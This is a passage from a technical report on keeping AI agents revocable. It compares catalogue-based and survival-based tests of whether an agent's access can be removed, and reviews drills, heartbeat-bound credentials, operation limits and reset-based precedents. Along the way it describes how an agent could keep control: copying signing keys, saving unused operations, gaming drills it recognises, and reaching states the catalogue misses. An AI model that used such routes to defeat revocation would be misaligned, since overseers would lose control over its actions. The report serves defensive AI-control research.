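| Window | Error rate per step of removal | The artifact test gives the higher figure if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| 20 steps | 0.01 | 0.818 |
| 990 steps | 0.001 | 0.371 |

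A catalogue has to be almost perfect to give more assurance than the survival test when removal is quick and well understood, but even a mediocre one may do better when removal is slow or poorly understood. Nobody seems to have measured q for an AI agent, and it would probably fall as the agent made more attempts to find an unlisted route.

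## Can the two tests be used together?

Overseers can use both definitions together. The artifact test takes fewer resources, so they can use it to decide where to apply the survival test. They can also use the survival test to improve the catalogue of access artifacts. Another option is to try a real removal instead of relying on the model.

### Sending flagged states to the survival test

The obvious way to combine the tests is to run the artifact test constantly and apply the survival test only to the states it flags. The verifier blocks a state if both tests classify it as persistent.

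Suppose an agent's work could lead to 1,000 states, 50 of them persistent. The artifact test flags 45 of the 50, along with 200 states that the overseers could clear. If the world model is accurate, the results are as follows.

| Method | States blocked | False alarms | Misses | Survival tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact test alone | 245 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Survival test on flagged states | 45 | 0 | 5 | 245 |
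| Survival test alone | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The combination removes the false alarms with about a quarter of the work of testing every state. But it keeps all five of the artifact test's misses, because a state that passes the artifact test never reaches the survival test. A verifier that read only the disk would have passed a firewall with the FIRESTARTER implant, however good its model of removal was. If the model of removal is wrong, the combination can miss more than the artifact test alone, since the survival test may clear a key that the overseers can't revoke.

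Running the survival test on a random sample of the states that pass would improve the check with little extra work. In this example, a sample of 300 would include at least one of the five misses about 92% of the time. Sampling would also give overseers an estimate of q, the chance that a state with no listed items is revocable. But the estimate describes the agent's present behaviour, and Goodhart's law suggests that an agent under pressure to pass will reach the missed states more often.

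### Rebuilding the catalogue in advance

The overseers can also run the survival test first, before the agent starts work, to find out which artifacts defeat revocation, alone or together. They build the catalogue from the results. While the agent works, the verifier only has to match states against that catalogue.

When the agent in the small account restores one item per round and the overseers can't suspend the account, no single item defeats revocation, but every pair does. The new catalogue therefore has three entries ({S, K}, {S, J} and {K, J}) and flags four states instead of seven. If only the job reacts and the overseers have two rounds, the catalogue has a single entry, {S, K, J}.

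If an extra item never helps the overseers, the catalogue can list only the smallest dangerous combinations, because any state that contains one of them is also persistent. For an account with 40 items, testing every single item, pair and triple takes 10,700 survival tests, compared with about a trillion for testing every state. However, these tests will miss combinations of four or more items that are dangerous only together.

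Combinations also matter in real permission systems. In the five-statement login policy, for example, the agent lost access only when the overseers closed both of its routes. *VERA* (2026) describes a method of revoking authority among AI agents from different organisations. The method requires a system to work out the joint effect of several revocations directly instead of adding up their separate effects. Zhu and Wang use a format similar to that of the rebuilt catalogue. For each piece of ongoing work, they record the smallest sets of approvals that would be enough to authorise it.

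Some entries have to describe something missing. For example, an entry to catch an agent that deletes the overseers' administrator account could be "a key is present and the administrator account is absent". Other entries may need to cover past authorisations as well as current access. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites earlier work on why correct revocation can require this history. The state would then have to record who granted what, and when.

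The rebuilt catalogue is a compressed form of the stored set of revocable states, so it goes out of date whenever the overseers' powers change. It also can't include a route that the world model omits. Unlike the filter, though, it catches dangerous items that are in the world model but that nobody had thought to list.

### What a revocation drill proves

In a revocation drill, the overseers try to remove an agent's access and then check whether any survived. This tests the real system, including where it differs from the model.

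A drill tests one plan against one response from one starting state. Passing it proves that the plan ended the kinds of control the overseers checked for, against what the agent did on that occasion, for as long as they watched. It doesn't prove that the state is revocable, because the survival test covers every response the agent could make. A failed drill is more conclusive because it proves that the plan can fail from that state, although a different plan might still work.

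Drills are more informative when someone tries to defeat them. The overseers can give a stand-in, such as a security team or a second agent, the same access as the working agent and tell it to try to keep that access. Because the stand-in has been told to resist, this also reduces the problem of agents behaving well when they recognise a drill. The working agent might still know a way to keep access that the stand-in doesn't.

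Overseers also need to be careful about what they accept as success. In Zhu and Wang's queued-message example, work outlasted both a cancelled task and a revoked token. Even checking every service in turn can miss remaining work. Suppose one service reports that it has nothing to send, then sends a message. Before the message arrives, a second service reports that it has received nothing. Both reports are true, but the message can still set off an action. Zhu and Wang therefore account for every message between services and never treat a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

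*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, lists what to record when someone revokes an agent's authority: the time, how long the revocation took to spread, the actions the agent completed before then and the exposure that remains. If the revocation exceeds its declared time limit, people have to handle it as an incident. Keeping the same records during a drill would let overseers correct the delays in their world model and then rebuild the catalogue.

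### Credentials that expire without a heartbeat

So far, access has continued until the overseers acted to end it. A system can instead be designed so that access ends unless someone renews it.

This is especially useful for agents that create helper agents. If overseers stop the parent, its helpers may keep working with tokens that stay valid for an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along such chains a "largely unsolved" problem when services accept tokens without contacting a central authority. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a solution:

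1. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, once in every interval of length Δ.
2. A helper attaches a recent heartbeat to each request, together with its own signature.
3. The service checks both signatures and rejects the request if the heartbeat is older than a limit W.

The service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, so revocation works even if the network fails. Once the heartbeats stop, the helpers lose access within W + Δ + ε, where ε is the largest error in the clocks. The bound includes Δ because a heartbeat records only the interval in which the parent signed it, not the exact moment. If W is 30 seconds, Δ is 10 seconds and ε is 1 second, the bound is 41 seconds.

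The proof covers anything the helpers might do, which is what the survival test requires. In one experiment, Deochake instructed a helper to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It made ten attempts after the revocation, and all of them failed. In another, Deochake shut down the parent of five helpers. With ordinary tokens, the helpers made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

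The bound depends on the parent's signing key staying inside protected hardware. An agent that copied the key could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the overseers would have to tell every service to reject that key. The overseers must also be able to stop the parent, and the time they take to notice a problem adds to the 41 seconds. If helpers have helpers of their own, services should check a heartbeat from every ancestor. Otherwise a helper that ignored the shutdown could keep signing heartbeats for the agents below it.

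### Limits on operations

For fast agents, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, works out what such a limit guarantees. Once an agent has used its n operations, it has to ask a central authority for more, and the authority refuses if someone has revoked the permission. An agent that has used k operations at the moment of revocation has n − k left, so it can carry out at most n operations after that, however fast it works.

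Parakhin simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per time step. After revocation, the agent completed 6,000 operations with a credential that expired after 60 steps, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 operations. Those figures follow directly from the definitions. In a simulation of slower agents that processed payments, the operation limit did slightly worse than expiry, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations compared with 29.9.

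The bound applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions could carry out 10n operations. It also holds only if the agent can't reset the count or avoid it by using several services at once. Parakhin points out that a hostile agent could choose the n most harmful operations.

On the survival test, an operation limit has a more basic weakness because it sets no deadline. An agent could save its last operation for a year, so its access would be persistent for any shorter window. Credentials should therefore have both an operation limit and a time limit, for example 50 operations or 41 seconds, whichever comes first. They also shouldn't allow the agent to create new credentials, since it could then use one saved operation to start again.

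These designs make the two tests agree more often. If every service enforces the limits, overseers know in advance how long each limited credential can last, so the artifact test can ignore those credentials and flag only the ones without limits. Its verdicts on credentials will then nearly match those of the survival test. The tests can still disagree about other routes, such as an unpatched flaw or work that a service has already accepted.

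### Earlier systems with formal guarantees

Researchers in other fields have proved that control can return to its rightful holder after an intrusion or a fault, but they define that return in different ways.

In messaging, an intruder who copies someone's secret keys may be able to read later messages too. In *On Post-compromise Security* (2016), Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt were the first to formally define how security can return after a compromise, and they proved that it does in two settings. In one, the intruder can use the victim's key for a time but never copies it. In the other, the intruder copies the key, but the two correspondents later complete an exchange without interference and so obtain a new shared secret. In *How fast do you heal?*, Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues compare protocols by how many messages this recovery takes, much as Parakhin measures revocation in operations.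 Recovery makes the copied keys useless for future messages, but it doesn't remove an intruder who is still on the device and can copy the new keys too.

Computers that control machinery have to complete certain tasks on time. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) use a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer from read-only storage if a critical task runs late. They derive conditions under which every critical task still meets its deadline, even if it has to start again. This guarantees that the critical tasks recover, but not that a restart removes an attacker. The proof assumes that faults can stop critical tasks from producing output but can't change that output, and that restarts don't come too close together. A hostile program could break these assumptions, or it could avoid a restart by letting the critical tasks finish on time.

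The closest precedent for the survival test is from 2019, when Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, considered devices such as traffic lights that a central server manages. The server "dominates" a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. This has to work even if an intruder controls all of the device's ordinary software. Their system, CIDER, does it in three steps:

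1. After a reset, protected startup code runs first. It checks that the server approves the device's software, and replaces the software if not.
2. The startup code then locks itself against changes, with a hardware lock that only another reset can open, and starts a timer.
3. The ordinary software has to keep obtaining signed tickets from the server to postpone the timer. If the server refuses, the timer runs out and resets the device.

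An intruder can't forge a ticket or stop the timer, so refusing to cooperate only leads to a reset. This guarantee holds only if the hardware works, the critical startup code has no flaws, the server is secure and nobody can block the network indefinitely. The software may fetch approval for its next start in advance, to avoid contacting the server every time. Compromised software that has done so survives one extra reset, so removing it with a one-day timer could take about two days.

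*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that neither CIDER nor its successor, Lazarus, gives the unconditional recovery it promised. Attackers could make devices unavailable by tampering with the tickets, and could prevent recovery altogether by exploiting a weakness in the trusted code. Overseers should therefore treat a proved bound as conditional on its assumptions and test those assumptions separately.

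A reset of this kind doesn't depend on which program the device runs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the same advantage for safety monitors on aircraft, because engineers don't have to repeat the verification each time they change the main controller. This would suit AI agents, whose underlying models change often.

| Mechanism | What it ends | Bound | What can remain |
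|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-bound credentials | new requests from a stopped parent's helpers | W + Δ + ε | work that services have already accepted |
| Operation limit | use of one permission | n operations | unused operations, with no deadline |
| Post-compromise security | the use of copied keys on later messages | depends on the protocol | an intruder still on the device |
| Restart from read-only storage | faults that silence critical tasks | the tasks' deadlines | hostile software that lets critical tasks finish on time |
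| Forced reset with approved software | an intruder's control of the device | the timer period, or about twice that with advance approval | keys and copies held elsewhere |

### Interrupted work and failed renewals

Stopping a parent agent also stops its helpers, including any that are doing useful work for someone else. *VERA* would keep active a helper that had another valid source of authority, but in Deochake's design each helper has only one parent. Overseers could give a shared helper a separate credential for each project, but they would then have more credentials to track and would have to make sure the helper didn't use one project's credential to finish another's cancelled work.

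Renewal can also fail when nobody intended to revoke anything. With Deochake's recommended settings, a legitimate group of agents freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly rejected only 0.15% of requests. But real failures often affect every agent at once. If the parent's server went down for ten minutes, all of the parent's helpers would be idle for more than nine minutes.

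Making the system more tolerant of failures usually makes revocation slower. In the same simulation, raising the age limit W from 10 to 30 seconds cut wrongful rejections from 1.11% to 0.15%, but it also lets helpers continue for another 20 seconds after a real revocation. A parent can hand out heartbeats for the next three intervals in advance, so that its helpers keep working through a short failure. This can lengthen the revocation bound by as much as 30 seconds, unless the overseers can reach the services and cancel the parent's key. Sending heartbeats by two separate paths avoids this trade-off as long as the paths don't fail together.

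A stricter design makes outages worse. In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), a device needs the current heartbeat to obtain the next one, so one that misses a single period can't rejoin by itself. This is a good way to exclude a device that someone has stolen and taken apart, but a brief network failure could exclude uncompromised devices too.

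Reducing access after a failed renewal is often better than ending it. Xu and colleagues suggest a protected "safe mode" in which, for example, a lift keeps running without its remote functions while the server is unreachable. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* adds a similar minimal mode and reports that availability during a network attack rose from 1.66% under Lazarus to 99.95%, counting time in that mode as available. An agent without a fresh heartbeat could be allowed to save its work but not to make payments or create credentials. The specification would then need a rule for whether saving work counts as control.

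### Powers that could be misused

A strong removal mechanism could itself give an agent persistent access if the agent gained control of it. CIDER's guarantee assumes a secure server because anyone who obtained the server's signing key could install software on every device it manages. An agent with that key would have persistent access to all of them. Any catalogue of access artifacts should list such keys first, and the survival test should include their theft among the agent's possible responses.

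Overseers may also be careless or dishonest. Someone who can withhold heartbeats can halt an agent's work, which could do serious harm in a hospital or a power network, but they can't make the agent do anything new, as someone who can force a device to run code of their choice could. Overseers who only need to end an agent's access should therefore be able to stop it but not replace its software. Requiring two people to approve new software would limit misuse with little drawback, but requiring two people to stop an agent at night could delay the removal until after the revocation window has closed.
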